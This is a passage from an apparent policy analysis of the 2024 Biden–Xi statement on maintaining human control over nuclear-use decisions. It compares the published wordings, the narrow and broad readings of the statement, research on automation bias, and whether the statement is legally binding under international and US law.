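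Lawfare raises the possibility of "reactive devaluation", the tendency to think less of an offer because an adversary made it. This is plausible, but it is a general observation about negotiators and isn't based on anything Chinese officials said. The United States was also offering nothing new in return, since it had already made the promise on its own.

The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada suggests that China preferred rules made at the UN and wanted to keep pace with the United States in military AI. The preference for the UN may explain China's decision in Seoul, but not the outcome at Woodside, where Xi could have made the same kind of two-leader statement that he made a year later.

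None of these explanations comes from a Chinese official. China's account of the Geneva talks does mention the protest against US restrictions and the preference for the UN, but the rest is inference.

It is also unclear why Xi changed his mind between September and November 2024. In Seoul, China would have been one of more than sixty countries endorsing a text organized by South Korea and its co-hosts, whereas Xi made the Lima statement with Biden alone. The Lima wording was also narrower, leaving out the actions that inform and carry out a nuclear decision. Chinese experts have identified possible uses for AI in those actions, according to the Jamestown Foundation. Both changes would have eased the worries that Zhao described, but there is no direct evidence that either persuaded Xi.

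### Four tests for a subject

Rivals have sometimes found it easy to help each other with nuclear safety. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent unauthorized nuclear detonation. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues explain that both countries saw a clear benefit in preventing accidental escalation, and that the devices were simple enough to describe without giving away weapons secrets (*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025). They also warn that cooperation becomes riskier when it might improve a rival's capabilities.

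That case and the diplomacy that led to the Lima statement suggest four tests for choosing what a narrow commitment should cover. The fourth test also draws on Sullivan's observation that private companies, not the government, drive AI development in the United States.

| Test | Nuclear decisions | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Do both sides fear the same outcome? | Yes | Partly |
| Can both promise without losing an advantage? | Yes, for now | No |
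| Does the promise fit in a sentence? | Yes | Only if it is very vague |
| Does each government control whoever must keep it? | Yes | Mostly |

In the nuclear case, both sides fear a war that neither leader ordered. Jiang, in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, warns that a nuclear crisis triggered by AI could be catastrophic, and his first recommendation is that the two leaders reaffirm human control. With autonomous weapons, both sides fear an accident that escalates, as the experts' war games showed, but each may also fear losing a battle to an enemy whose weapons react faster.

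This is why the second test separates the two subjects most clearly. Neither country is known to want software to decide on nuclear use, so neither gives up anything it plans to have. China's worry about limiting its options suggests that this could change. Military AI, by contrast, is already a "powerful tool for enhancing combat effectiveness" and a field of competition between the two countries, according to an article in China-US Focus. The major powers accept that humans remain responsible for decisions, but they may want to leave the exact limits on autonomy undecided, according to RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore.

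China's definition of an autonomous weapon shows how the second and third tests interact. Breaking Defense reports that it covers only weapons that have no human oversight and that nobody can switch off after release. Very few armed forces would want such a weapon, so both countries could renounce it without giving up anything they want, but the promise would restrict almost no real systems. A broader definition would restrict weapons that both countries want. Negotiators would then have to specify which targets, places and lengths of time they meant, as the delegates in Geneva did, and that would take more than one sentence.

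A leader could avoid definitions by promising to keep all weapons under human control, much as Zhang did at the UN. But an American general might take this to mean that a person must approve each attack, while a Chinese general might think it enough that someone can stop the weapon. "The decision to use nuclear weapons" is easier to recognize, though people can still read too much into the phrase. Bucknall and colleagues, for example, wrongly write that the two leaders also agreed to avoid integrating AI into nuclear command and control systems.

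Nuclear decisions and autonomous weapons differ less on the fourth test. A government can order its own armed forces to keep a promise, whether they have missiles or drones. But a promise between two governments would not restrain terrorists. Although no terrorist group has a nuclear arsenal, Sullivan warns that terrorists could use AI-enabled drones to strike with little or no notice.

The tests come partly from the Lima case, so we would expect Lima to pass them. They also fit a later failure. In February 2026 the United States and China declined to sign a 20-point declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain, according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026). The declaration covered human oversight of AI-enabled weapons, chains of command, risk assessment and training. However, Trump had replaced Biden by then, and his administration might have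 refused a shorter text too.

Woodside is harder to explain with the four tests. Nuclear decisions would have passed all of them in November 2023, but China held out for another year. A suitable subject makes a promise possible, but the timing depends on the rest of the relationship. The second test also favours promises that require neither side to give anything up, which raises the separate question of what such promises are worth.

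For a government that wants to go further, the tests are probably most useful for finding a smaller part of a difficult subject. Jiang proposes that the United States and China explore a ban on unmanned platforms that carry nuclear weapons. The ban would cover a small part of the debate on autonomous weapons, and nobody would have to define autonomy, because the ban would depend on whether a platform has a crew on board. Both governments control their own nuclear forces, and both have reason to fear losing contact with a nuclear-armed drone. The proposal may not pass the second test, because Russia is already developing such a weapon and either the United States or China might want to keep the option of building one.

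## How to word the promise, and what human control leaves out

Knowing exactly what Biden and Xi promised in Lima requires comparing several versions. Washington issued one, and Beijing issued two in English the next morning. Beijing's second version is closer to Washington's than to Beijing's first.

### The published versions

China's main account of the meeting is its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024). Its nuclear sentence matches the American one, except that the leaders "stressed" the need for human control rather than affirming it. The larger difference is that the Chinese readout lacks the American sentences on AI risks and military AI, so the nuclear sentence directly follows a line about international cooperation and "AI for good for all". About three and a half hours later, according to the time stamps, the ministry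 published its spokesperson's overview of the meeting, which includes everything the readout lacked.

| | White House readout | Chinese readout | Chinese spokesperson's overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI risks and safety | Leaders affirm the need to address them | Absent | Leaders affirm the need to deal with them |
| Human control of nuclear use | "affirmed the need" | "stressed the need" | "affirmed the need" |
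| Military AI | "prudent and responsible manner" | Absent | "prudent and responsible attitude" |
| Position of the nuclear point | Within a paragraph on AI | Just before the closing courtesies | Under "common understandings" |

Beijing evidently accepted the sentence on military AI, because its spokesperson listed it among the leaders' common understandings. We can only guess why the main readout omits it. Officials may have wanted to draw less attention to military subjects in the text that Chinese newspapers would print, or one office may have worked from a shorter draft. But someone who read only the readout would conclude that Xi had agreed to nothing about AI in the armed forces. Two governments can avoid this by agreeing on one text and both publishing it, which would also prevent arguments between their lawyers over which version counts.

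Xinhua, China's state news agency, added another variant the same morning. Its short English report, *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), says the leaders stressed "human control, instead of AI," over the decision. Commentators often mention AI too. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, for example, summarizes the agreement as saying that AI should never be allowed to decide to use nuclear weapons. Naming AI makes the purpose clearer but may also narrow the promise. An automatic launch system could consist of old-fashioned sensors and switches, and a government that owned one could truthfully claim that it had not put AI in charge.

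The Chinese-language report, by the Xinhua journalists Han and Yang, makes the nuclear point in the last clause of a long sentence about AI governance, so it links the point to AI more tightly than either government's English does. The clause has no verb of its own like "affirmed" or "stressed" and begins with 应, "should". It reads 应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定, and the grammar allows two translations. The natural one is that the two countries should maintain human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The other is that they should uphold the decision that humans control the use of nuclear weapons, where "decision" means a policy already adopted. On that translation, humans would control the use itself, which might include carrying out a launch as well as ordering it. China's official English supports the natural translation, which is probably what the drafters meant.

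In every version, the leaders want to "maintain" human control, which implies that both countries already have it. They affirm or stress the need to do so, but do not state that either country "will" do anything.

### What the longer formula contains

The US commitment in the Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) was fuller than the 2024 joint statement. It requires a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use.

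The Lima sentence keeps only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It drops "informing", which covered the satellites, radars and analysis from which a president learns whether an attack is under way, and "executing", which covered everything between the president's order and the explosion. It also drops "terminate". Each further strike in a nuclear war would presumably need another decision to use nuclear weapons, which the Lima sentence covers, but it does not cover a decision to stop.

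Su and colleagues note that American doctrine divides nuclear command into five functions: situational awareness, planning, decision making, force direction and force management. Biden and Xi's promise covers only decision making. The equivalent Chinese term for nuclear command refers mainly to the software and applications in technical command systems, so even if Xi had accepted the longer formula, the two governments might have applied it to different things.

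The longer formula is also inexact, because "critical" can be read broadly. Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) lists predictive maintenance, in which software forecasts when a part will fail, among the areas where AI could make nuclear forces more efficient. Few people would want to ban this use, but a failed part could prevent a missile from launching, so one could argue that the maintenance software is critical to executing a launch order.

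In one respect, the Lima wording is stronger than "in the loop". A human is in the loop if nothing happens until that person acts, even if they understand little or have no real alternative. "Control" suggests more, but it is also a looser word. Su and colleagues point out that one country may take human control to mean a human in the loop, while another takes it to mean a human "on the loop", who watches a system that acts by itself and can step in to stop it. The difference matters greatly for nuclear weapons, because a launch would go ahead if the person on the loop was dead or cut off. American usage has become looser too. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) reports that US officials want humans "in or at least on the loop", although they also insist that a machine alone will never decide to use nuclear weapons.

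Leaving out "informing and executing" was very likely deliberate, since China had declined to endorse the longer formula in Seoul two months earlier.

### Eight systems under two readings

The short wording of the Lima sentence allows two readings. On a narrow reading, a person must make the final choice to use a nuclear weapon, and software may do anything before or after that. On a broad reading, controlling a decision includes controlling whatever informs it and carries it out, so the sentence means the same as the longer 2022 formula.

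The table sorts eight systems by whether the promise requires people to stay in control of what the system does. The first three rows correspond to strategic warning, adaptive targeting and decision support, the subsystems that *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) examines.

| System | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Early-warning software that labels sensor readings as an attack or a false alarm | Not covered | Covered |
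| Software that recommends nuclear targets | Not covered | Covered |
| AI summary of a crisis for the president | Not covered | Covered |
| Automatic transmission of a launch order | Not covered | Covered |
| Automatic retaliation that a leader switches on in advance | Unclear | Covered |
| Nuclear-armed vehicle that steers itself | Unclear | Covered |
| Cyber operation against a rival's nuclear command systems | Not covered | Unclear |
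| Conventional strike on a rival's nuclear forces with AI-guided weapons | Not covered | Not covered |

On the narrow reading, the promise does not clearly cover any of the eight. It rules out software that decides by itself to start a nuclear war, but neither government is known to want such software.

It is unclear whether a promise of human control permits automatic retaliation, because people can disagree about when the decision takes place. Suppose a leader in a crisis switches on a system that will launch if it detects nuclear explosions and loses contact with the capital. A defender of the system can argue that a human made the decision by switching it on. A critic can reply that nobody made a decision at the time of the launch, when the leader may already have been dead.

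The Soviet dead hand was meant for that situation, but leaders could also want such a machine for making threats. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, argue that a nuclear threat may be more credible if the leader has handed over control to an automated system that would carry it out, because backing down is then harder. If they are right, the temptation to give up control would be strongest in a confrontation between nuclear powers, which is when the Lima promise would matter most.

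Pre-delegation is a similar arrangement in which a leader authorizes a military commander in advance to fire if communications fail. It may be dangerous, but it is consistent with human control on either reading because the commander is human.

Whether a person has decided to use a self-steering nuclear vehicle depends on its orders. If a president sends an underwater drone to destroy a named port, a person has made that decision. If the president sends it on patrol with instructions to attack under certain conditions, its software has to determine whether those conditions have arisen.

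The cyber case is unclear on the broad reading because the Lima sentence doesn't specify whose human control the leaders want to maintain. A state that fed false data into its rival's warning network would leave a human in charge there, but that person would be deciding on forged evidence, which one could call a violation. Even the broad reading doesn't cover a conventional strike on bombers or missile silos, since the attacker uses no nuclear weapon and the victim's leader still chooses how to respond. A promise about human control would therefore do little about AI-enabled conventional weapons, which Su and colleagues treat as one of the three main ways in which AI could upset nuclear stability. States without nuclear weapons can acquire these conventional weapons, and some nuclear-armed states have begun to write the threat into their doctrines.

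The narrow reading has better support in the text, since the leaders left out words that the United States had adopted and China had refused. The best argument for the broad reading is that a president who approves whatever an AI system recommends makes the decision only formally, which falls short of "control".

### How a person can decide and control little

Several experiments have measured automation bias. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then usually received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was correct.

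People with the least background in AI changed their answers an estimated 20% of the time when the advice came from an AI. The rate was 25% among people with a moderate background and 16% among those with the most. People seem to become more trusting of AI when they learn a little about it, then more careful as they learn a lot more. Some of the advice was right, so a changed answer was not necessarily a mistake.

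Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, used the same task to count the mistakes. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Those percentages appear to be shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right. A false alarm is more like the trials in which the AI was wrong, and the adjusted estimates for those are about twice as high, at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

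The cadets' lower rate is encouraging. Kahn and colleagues suspect that military training explains it, though their study design cannot prove this. The public took the test three years before the cadets and got 52% of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, while the cadets got 77%. The cadets' rate was still lower after the researchers adjusted for practice scores.

A less comforting result is that cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested, against 4.6% when they read that it was still in testing. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but the adviser described as tested was no more likely to be right in the experiment, so the cadets' extra trust was based only on the description.

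People can also be too suspicious of machines. In the same trials, both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45% of the time, by the researchers' count. This figure is probably too high, because the number of trials suggests that it includes rounds in which the participant had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Real accidents have involved both too little trust in machines and too much. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting the combat system's correct identification of the plane as civilian. In 2003, errors by the automated systems of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people, which Horowitz and Kahn partly blame on an established practice of relying on the automated settings.

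*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes a study closer to the decision to kill. Participants had to tell enemy combatants from civilians in a simulation, and they reversed their identifications when a robot disagreed, even though its disagreements were random. It made no difference whether the robot was physically present or on a screen.

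Removing the AI before the final decision may not help either. In one of three experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away. A president who turned off an AI system before deciding could still be influenced by what it had shown.

Participants in the field study *Robots in the moral loop* were warier. They received advice on a military moral dilemma, and those advised by a robot often questioned whether a machine could understand morality. None of them mentioned following the advice blindly, though people may not notice when they do. One participant called the system "useful for intel, but I do not particularly trust it for advice". An officer with this attitude would never let a machine decide on nuclear use, but might well let it describe what was happening. The Lima sentence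 does not cover that part of the process.

None of these people were deciding whether to start a nuclear war. A president would have advisers and, according to the 2022 review, time for full deliberation in the most plausible scenarios. But there is reason to expect more automation bias with nuclear warning. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research which found that people make more of these errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A good warning system might be right every day for decades, so its operators would trust it by the time it made a serious mistake.

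Adding more people to the chain may help less than expected. If three officers each had an 8.3% chance of accepting a false alarm and judged it independently, all three would accept it about once in 1,750 cases (0.083³ ≈ 0.0006). But if they all look at the output of one system, and the second and third officers know that the first believed it, their errors are no longer independent. The chance that all three are wrong could then be almost as high as 8.3%. The 8.3% figure comes from pictures of aircraft, so the calculation only illustrates how shared information weakens a series of human checks.

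### Whether the vagueness was worth it

Negotiators still have to decide whether to insist on more exact wording. Joe Wang, the former National Security Council official, saw an advantage in the loose wording of the 2023 declaration on military AI, telling Breaking Defense that "it gives us some wiggle room". Campaigners want a binding ban on autonomous weapons because the loose wording allows so many of them.

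The case for vague wording in the Lima statement is fairly strong. China had refused the longer formula and accepted the shorter one, so more precise wording would probably have prevented an agreement in 2024. A detailed list of systems would also reveal something about how each country commands its nuclear forces, and it would soon be out of date.

Vague wording could let either country build something the other fears and claim to have kept its word. It can also lead to false accusations. Suppose China reads the promise narrowly and installs AI in its early-warning network. China would believe it had kept the promise, but an American official who reads it broadly would see a violation. The two governments would then trust each other less than if they had promised nothing.

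How much vagueness to accept should depend on what the two countries would have to give up to remove it. The uncertainty about when a decision takes place looks easy to settle. The leaders could affirm, for example, that only a human being, deciding at the time, may order the use of nuclear weapons. This would exclude both automatic retaliation and a nuclear drone that attacks when preset conditions are met, without revealing anything about either country's command system. Each country would give up an option that it is not known to be using. China might still object if it is as wary of limiting its future choices as Tong Zhao believes, but Washington would learn something useful from a refusal.

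A promise about the systems that inform a decision is harder to word. An article in War on the Rocks proposes that states set a maximum acceptable probability of an accidental nuclear launch. Such a limit would cover errors that spread through a command system whether or not a person is in the loop. But no accidental nuclear launch has ever occurred, so there is no record from which to estimate the probability. Each government would have to rely on its own models, and neither would have much reason to believe the other's.

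In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) propose judging systems by what they do rather than by labels such as "human-in-the-loop". They write about conventional weapons, and would require closer oversight of any system that depends on machine learning and helps to decide or advise on lethal force, even if a human supervises it. If applied to nuclear weapons, this criterion would cover the first three systems in the table. It would work better for choosing which systems to examine than which to prohibit, because it would cover good warning software as well as bad.

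Experts at a Federation of American Scientists workshop (2025) worried less about AI output that people can check without time pressure than about output that is meant for rapid decisions and that nobody can check. That distinction might be easier to use in a promise. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation similarly wants decision-makers to have tools for assessing an AI's conclusions. Two leaders could therefore promise not to base a nuclear decision on AI output that people had no time or means to check. But launching on warning leaves little time for such checks, so the promise would press any country that keeps that option open to reconsider its whole nuclear posture.

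A smaller addition would be to mention automation bias. The 2023 American declaration asked states to train their personnel to resist it, but China did not join. Both countries have since accepted similar language in the Geneva elements on autonomous weapons. They could extend it to the people who handle nuclear warnings without defining "control".

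## How binding a summit statement is

Better wording could make the Lima promise clearer without making it legally binding. A text binds states under international law only if their governments meant it to, and the form they choose is often good evidence of what they meant.

### Five forms, from weakest to strongest

The table lists five common ways for two governments to record an agreement, with the costs for a US president.

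| Form | Cost of making it | Cost of leaving it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate readouts | The two sides agree on a point, and each writes its own text | None in law; a government can simply stop repeating the point |
| Joint statement | The two sides agree on every word | None in law, but the other side can quote the shared text |
| Non-binding memorandum | Officials draft detailed terms, often with legal advice | None in law, though many memoranda ask for notice |
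| Executive agreement | The president needs a legal basis and must report to Congress | Leaving outside the agreed terms or treaty law is a breach |
| Ratified treaty | Two-thirds of the senators present must consent | The same as for an executive agreement |

The Lima statement took the weakest form, in which each government makes its own announcement, so neither had to accept the other's account of the rest of the meeting. Barack Obama and Xi also announced their 2015 cybersecurity agreement separately. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2023), in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, do not count separate announcements as joint statements, because they have no shared text, but they refer to an underlying 2015 agreement that remains undisclosed. Nobody has reported a longer document behind the Lima sentence. But the two governments almost certainly agreed on its wording, because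 the Chinese spokesperson's English version is identical to the American one.

A joint statement takes more work, but afterwards neither side can claim that the other misreported what they agreed. The best-known US–China example is the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, which set out principles for relations between the two countries.

A memorandum of understanding often looks like a contract, with numbered articles and rules for amending or ending it. Calling a document a memorandum does not determine whether it is binding. In the 1990s the United States considered some of its defence memoranda binding, while Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom considered the same documents political commitments.

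Executive agreements and ratified treaties both count as treaties under international law, and states have the same duty to comply with them. They differ under American law. A president can make an executive agreement without the Senate, but it must be based on an earlier treaty, an act of Congress or the president's own constitutional powers. Most commentators think those powers cover only limited matters, such as recognizing governments and settling claims.

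The United States has used an executive agreement to reduce nuclear risk before. In 1971 it signed one with the Soviet Union in which each country committed to maintaining its safeguards against the accidental or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The Lima promise is similar in substance, so Biden could probably have offered Xi a binding version of it.

US presidents now rarely ask the Senate for a treaty. Bill Clinton submitted about 23 a year and Obama about five. When Congress asked Secretary of State John Kerry why the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was not a treaty, he said "you can't pass a treaty anymore." The other side sometimes insists on one anyway, as Russia did when George W. Bush offered it a non-binding deal on reducing nuclear weapons. Vladimir Putin held out for a binding text, partly to make sure the United States was committed. In Lima, China was the more reluctant side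 and had less reason to ask for a binding text.

### How international law decides whether a text binds

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is "governed by international law", whatever its title and however many documents it consists of. China is a party to the convention. The United States has not ratified it but accepts much of it as customary law. The definition includes no test for whether international law governs a particular text. The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, has worked that out case by case.

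The *Nuclear Tests* judgments of 1974 concerned promises that one state made alone. Australia and New Zealand had sued France over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. While the cases were pending, France's president and ministers announced that the 1974 atmospheric tests would be the last. The court held that these announcements bound France because it had made them publicly and with the intention of being bound. Nobody had to formally accept them or offer anything in return. Since Australia and New Zealand had got what they wanted, the court did not decide whether the tests were lawful. It also said that judges should interpret such statements narrowly when they limit a state's freedom of action.

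In *Aegean Sea Continental Shelf* (1978), the International Court of Justice interpreted an unsigned communiqué that the prime ministers of Greece and Turkey had issued when they met in Brussels in 1975. In it, they said that the court should resolve their dispute over the seabed, and Greece later brought the case alone. The court found that a joint communiqué can be a binding agreement, depending on its terms and the circumstances in which the leaders drew it up. But it held that these two leaders had not agreed that either country could sue without the other, so it had no jurisdiction.

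The text in *Qatar v. Bahrain* (1994) sounded even less formal, but it was binding. The two countries disputed several islands and shoals and their maritime boundary. In December 1990 their foreign ministers and Saudi Arabia's signed the minutes of a meeting in Doha. The minutes gave Saudi mediation until the following May and allowed the parties to go to the International Court of Justice after that. Bahrain's minister later said he had meant to sign only a political understanding. The court held that the minutes were an international agreement because they listed commitments the governments had accepted, and it saw no need to examine the minister's private intentions.

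*Bolivia v. Chile* (2018) is the closest of the four to the Lima case. Bolivia, which had lost its coast to Chile in a nineteenth-century war, argued that decades of Chilean notes, declarations and communiqués obliged Chile to negotiate over granting it sovereign access to the sea. The court disagreed by 12 votes to 3. It read a 1975 declaration signed by both presidents as a political document, because the promise to continue a dialogue did not amount to a duty to negotiate access. Bolivia also relied on two communiqués from 1986, which the court noted were separate documents with different wording.

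An unsigned communiqué can therefore bind a state, and even a declaration signed by two presidents might not be binding. The International Law Commission is trying to turn this case law into guidance. In June 2026, Fife presented it with five draft conclusions, under which the participants' common intention determines whether a text is binding. If the text doesn't state that intention, as the Lima statement doesn't, lawyers have to weigh all the evidence together, case by case. The Commission has not yet agreed on a list of what counts as evidence.

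Under the draft, a sentence declaring that a text is not legally binding would be "normally sufficient". Some in the drafting committee thought such a sentence should create a presumption that the text is not binding. Others worried that governments could then add it to a text full of obligations and escape them all.

A nonbinding text can still lead to a treaty. Bradley and colleagues give the example of a 1988 declaration on the Baltic Sea, which prepared the way for a binding convention in 1992.

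### Applying the tests to the Lima statement

American officials use a more detailed list. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023) sets out five criteria for an international agreement: the identity and intention of the parties, significance, specificity, at least two parties, and form. The table combines these with the factors from the court's judgments.

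| Test | The Lima statement | Points towards |
|---|---|---|
| Can the participants bind their states? | Yes, both are heads of state | Binding |
| Is the subject significant? | Yes, the use of nuclear weapons | Binding |
| Do at least two parties share the position? | Yes, both governments published it | Binding |
| Do the terms express an obligation? | The leaders "affirmed the need" for something | Not binding |
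| Are the terms specific enough to identify a breach? | Only in an extreme case | Not binding |
| Does the form suggest a legal agreement? | Separate texts, no signatures or final clauses | Not binding |
| Do the circumstances suggest one? | A general summit, with no legal dispute to settle | Not binding |
| Have the governments treated it as one since? | Neither is known to have done so | Not binding |

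The first three tests show only that Biden and Xi were able to make a binding agreement. The wording is the best evidence that they did not make one. The statement affirms a need, which expresses a view about what is necessary, whereas the Doha minutes set out steps and a date. The regulations give a promise to "help develop a more viable world economic system" as an example of language too vague for a binding agreement. "Human control" is more specific than that, but still open to very different readings. Vague language can be binding if the parties clearly intend it to be, as with some general articles of the UN Charter, but the states that signed the Charter knew they were making a treaty.

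The missing signatures matter less. Under the regulations, an unusual form is only evidence about intention, and even an oral arrangement can be an international agreement. The separate texts weigh more heavily against a binding agreement after *Bolivia v. Chile*, but their weight is reduced because the Chinese spokesperson used the same words as the White House.

Sullivan's briefing is also part of the circumstances. He called the sentence an agreement, but he had no assurance that Trump would carry it out. If he had believed that the United States had taken on a legal obligation, he would presumably have pointed out that it bound the next president as well.

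*Nuclear Tests* offers only weak support for treating each president's statement as a separate promise to the world, because the French officials in that case announced that a particular activity would stop, while Biden and Xi described a need. Estoppel, a rule that can prevent a state from abandoning a position on which another state has relied, also does little to make the statement binding. Bradley and colleagues note that state practice has not established that estoppel can make non-binding commitments binding, and Bolivia's estoppel argument failed.

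The Lima statement is therefore fairly clearly a political commitment, not a treaty. A binding version would not have to be much longer. The leaders could sign a shared text that says when it takes effect and in which each country "undertakes" to keep a human in control.

A binding agreement in two languages would also have required the two sides to settle on an official Chinese wording. Before a US official signs such an agreement, a government language officer must certify that both versions have the same meaning, and that officer might have caught an ambiguity like the one in Xinhua's report.

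### What a president can promise alone

Biden could make the promise without anyone's permission. Presidents make non-binding agreements on almost any subject, although Bradley and colleagues find no settled account of which part of the Constitution allows this. The most likely basis is the president's power to conduct diplomacy. On this view, a non-binding agreement is a statement of US policy that the president coordinates with another government and either side can abandon.

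The promise has no force in American law, so courts cannot enforce it and Congress does not have to respect it. A president can still order the armed forces to follow it, and Congress can put the same principle into a statute.

Bradley and colleagues built two databases to measure how often the United States makes such promises, because no office had kept a full record. They collected joint statements from the White House and the State Department, and obtained many of the more formal agreements through 23 freedom-of-information requests and lawsuits against three departments.

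| | Joint statements | Formal non-binding agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Number collected | More than 800 | More than 2,400 |
| Contain "will" | 84% | 69% |
| Contain "agreement" | 46% | 64% |
| Contain "shall" | 12% | 45% |
| Mainly about defence | 28% | 14% |
| Mainly about nonproliferation | 7% | 9% |

The State Department advises against all three words in non-binding texts because they can suggest a legal obligation. Officials evidently often ignore this advice, so one such word proves little about what a government intended. The Lima sentence contains none of them, which makes it look unusually cautious. But the percentages are for whole documents, and a single sentence is less likely to contain any of these words.

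The study also found that non-binding agreements were beginning to outnumber binding ones by 2016. The databases are incomplete, but nearly all the officials Bradley and colleagues interviewed had noticed their own agencies relying more on non-binding agreements. If anything, the count is too low, because the Defense Department identified more than 6,000 relevant documents but had handed over only several hundred when the study went to press.

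### Whether the statement had to go to Congress

The Case–Zablocki Act of 1972 originally required the government to report only binding agreements to Congress. An amendment passed in December 2022 extended it to some non-binding ones. The new rules had been in force for over a year when Biden and Xi met in Lima. Each month the State Department must send Congress the text of every "qualifying non-binding instrument" and explain the legal authority for it. It must also publish most of them within about four months.

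A text qualifies if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on US foreign policy. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Enhancing Transparency on International Agreements and Non-Binding Instruments* (2022) urged the government to include doubtful cases, and listed political significance and public interest among the relevant factors. The first US–China statement on AI and nuclear weapons arguably has both, but it required no new law or spending and repeated existing American policy.

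The government very probably had no duty to report the Lima statement to Congress. Under the State Department's regulations, if senior officials meet foreign counterparts and the government publishes the general outcomes within 30 days, the department will not send those outcomes to Congress "in most instances". The White House published its readout on the day of the meeting. The regulations allow exceptions, but the main purpose of the amendment was to reveal commitments that Congress could not otherwise see, and the Lima statement was public.

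The chair or the senior minority member of either foreign affairs committee can make a non-binding text reportable by writing to the secretary of state, and they do not have to identify the text by name. For the Lima statement, this power would be more useful than the ordinary reporting rule, because the State Department would have to hand over any accompanying papers as well as the sentence Congress has already seen.

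Such a request might fail because of the Act's largest exclusion, which covers any non-binding text that takes effect, or that officials carry out, under the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. Biden made the Lima promise as the country's chief diplomat, but the armed forces would have to keep it, so the government could argue that the exclusion applies. Bradley and colleagues think the exclusion holds even when a committee requests the text.

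A non-binding follow-up between the two defence ministries on AI in nuclear command would almost certainly fall within the exclusion. Congress might then learn less about a detailed promise than it did about the single sentence from Lima. The Senate committee accepted the exclusion to get the amendment passed, and encouraged the armed services and intelligence committees to monitor such texts themselves.

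### What a "common understanding" means in China

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed the nuclear sentence among the "common understandings" from Lima. The Chinese term, 共识 (*gongshi*), is also often translated as "consensus". It is not a category in China's 1990 law on concluding treaties, which covers treaties, agreements and other documents of that nature. The standing committee of the national legislature must ratify the most important of these, and nothing suggests that it ratified the Lima statement.

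The ministry uses the label loosely. Its list from Lima also includes seven principles for the relationship and a remark that the presidents spoke positively about existing dialogues. The same document uses much stronger language about three joint communiqués from 1972, 1979 and 1982, which deal largely with Taiwan. Xi said they "must be observed". The stronger language may reflect Taiwan's importance more than the communiqués' legal form, since Bradley and colleagues treat the 1972 communiqué as non-binding too.

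A common understanding can still matter politically. Chinese officials regularly call on Washington to carry out what the two presidents have agreed, and one of the seven lessons Xi listed in Lima was to match words with actions. Anyone in Beijing who wanted to automate a nuclear decision would have to argue against a position Xi himself has taken. Outsiders cannot tell how much this restrains China's armed forces. Because Xi is still in office and Biden is not, the statement may now have more authority in Beijing than in Washington.

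### What non-binding means in practice

If one country let a machine decide to use nuclear weapons, the other could not claim under international law that it had breached the Lima statement. If the commitment were in a treaty, the other country could demand reparation or take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps meant to make the offender comply.

But these remedies would be of little use here. Neither the United States nor China accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so neither could normally sue the other there without its consent. A state can also respond to a serious breach by suspending its own compliance. In this case, that would mean letting American machines decide on nuclear use because Chinese ones did, which would only make an accidental war more likely.

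The lack of a notice period is a bigger weakness. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) explains that under the Vienna Convention, a state can generally leave a treaty only on the treaty's terms or with the consent of all the parties. If the treaty does not mention withdrawal, a state may leave only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Many treaties set a notice period. Finke recommends four months for a possible treaty on AI, shorter than most in an earlier study of 86 agreements.

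Either government can abandon the Lima promise overnight without telling the other. Since neither can easily see what the other is doing with its command systems, advance warning would be valuable. Non-binding texts can provide for it, and 65% of the formal agreements that Bradley and colleagues collected have a clause on termination or withdrawal. Biden and Xi could have added a promise to give each other six months' notice before changing position. No court would enforce that promise, but a government that secretly changed its policy would also have deceived its rival.

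In return, the leaders avoided a slow approval process. Biden had nine weeks left in office, far too little time to get a treaty through the Senate. By Sullivan's account, the sentence still took more than a year to negotiate, so the weak legal form saved time mainly after the two sides had agreed.

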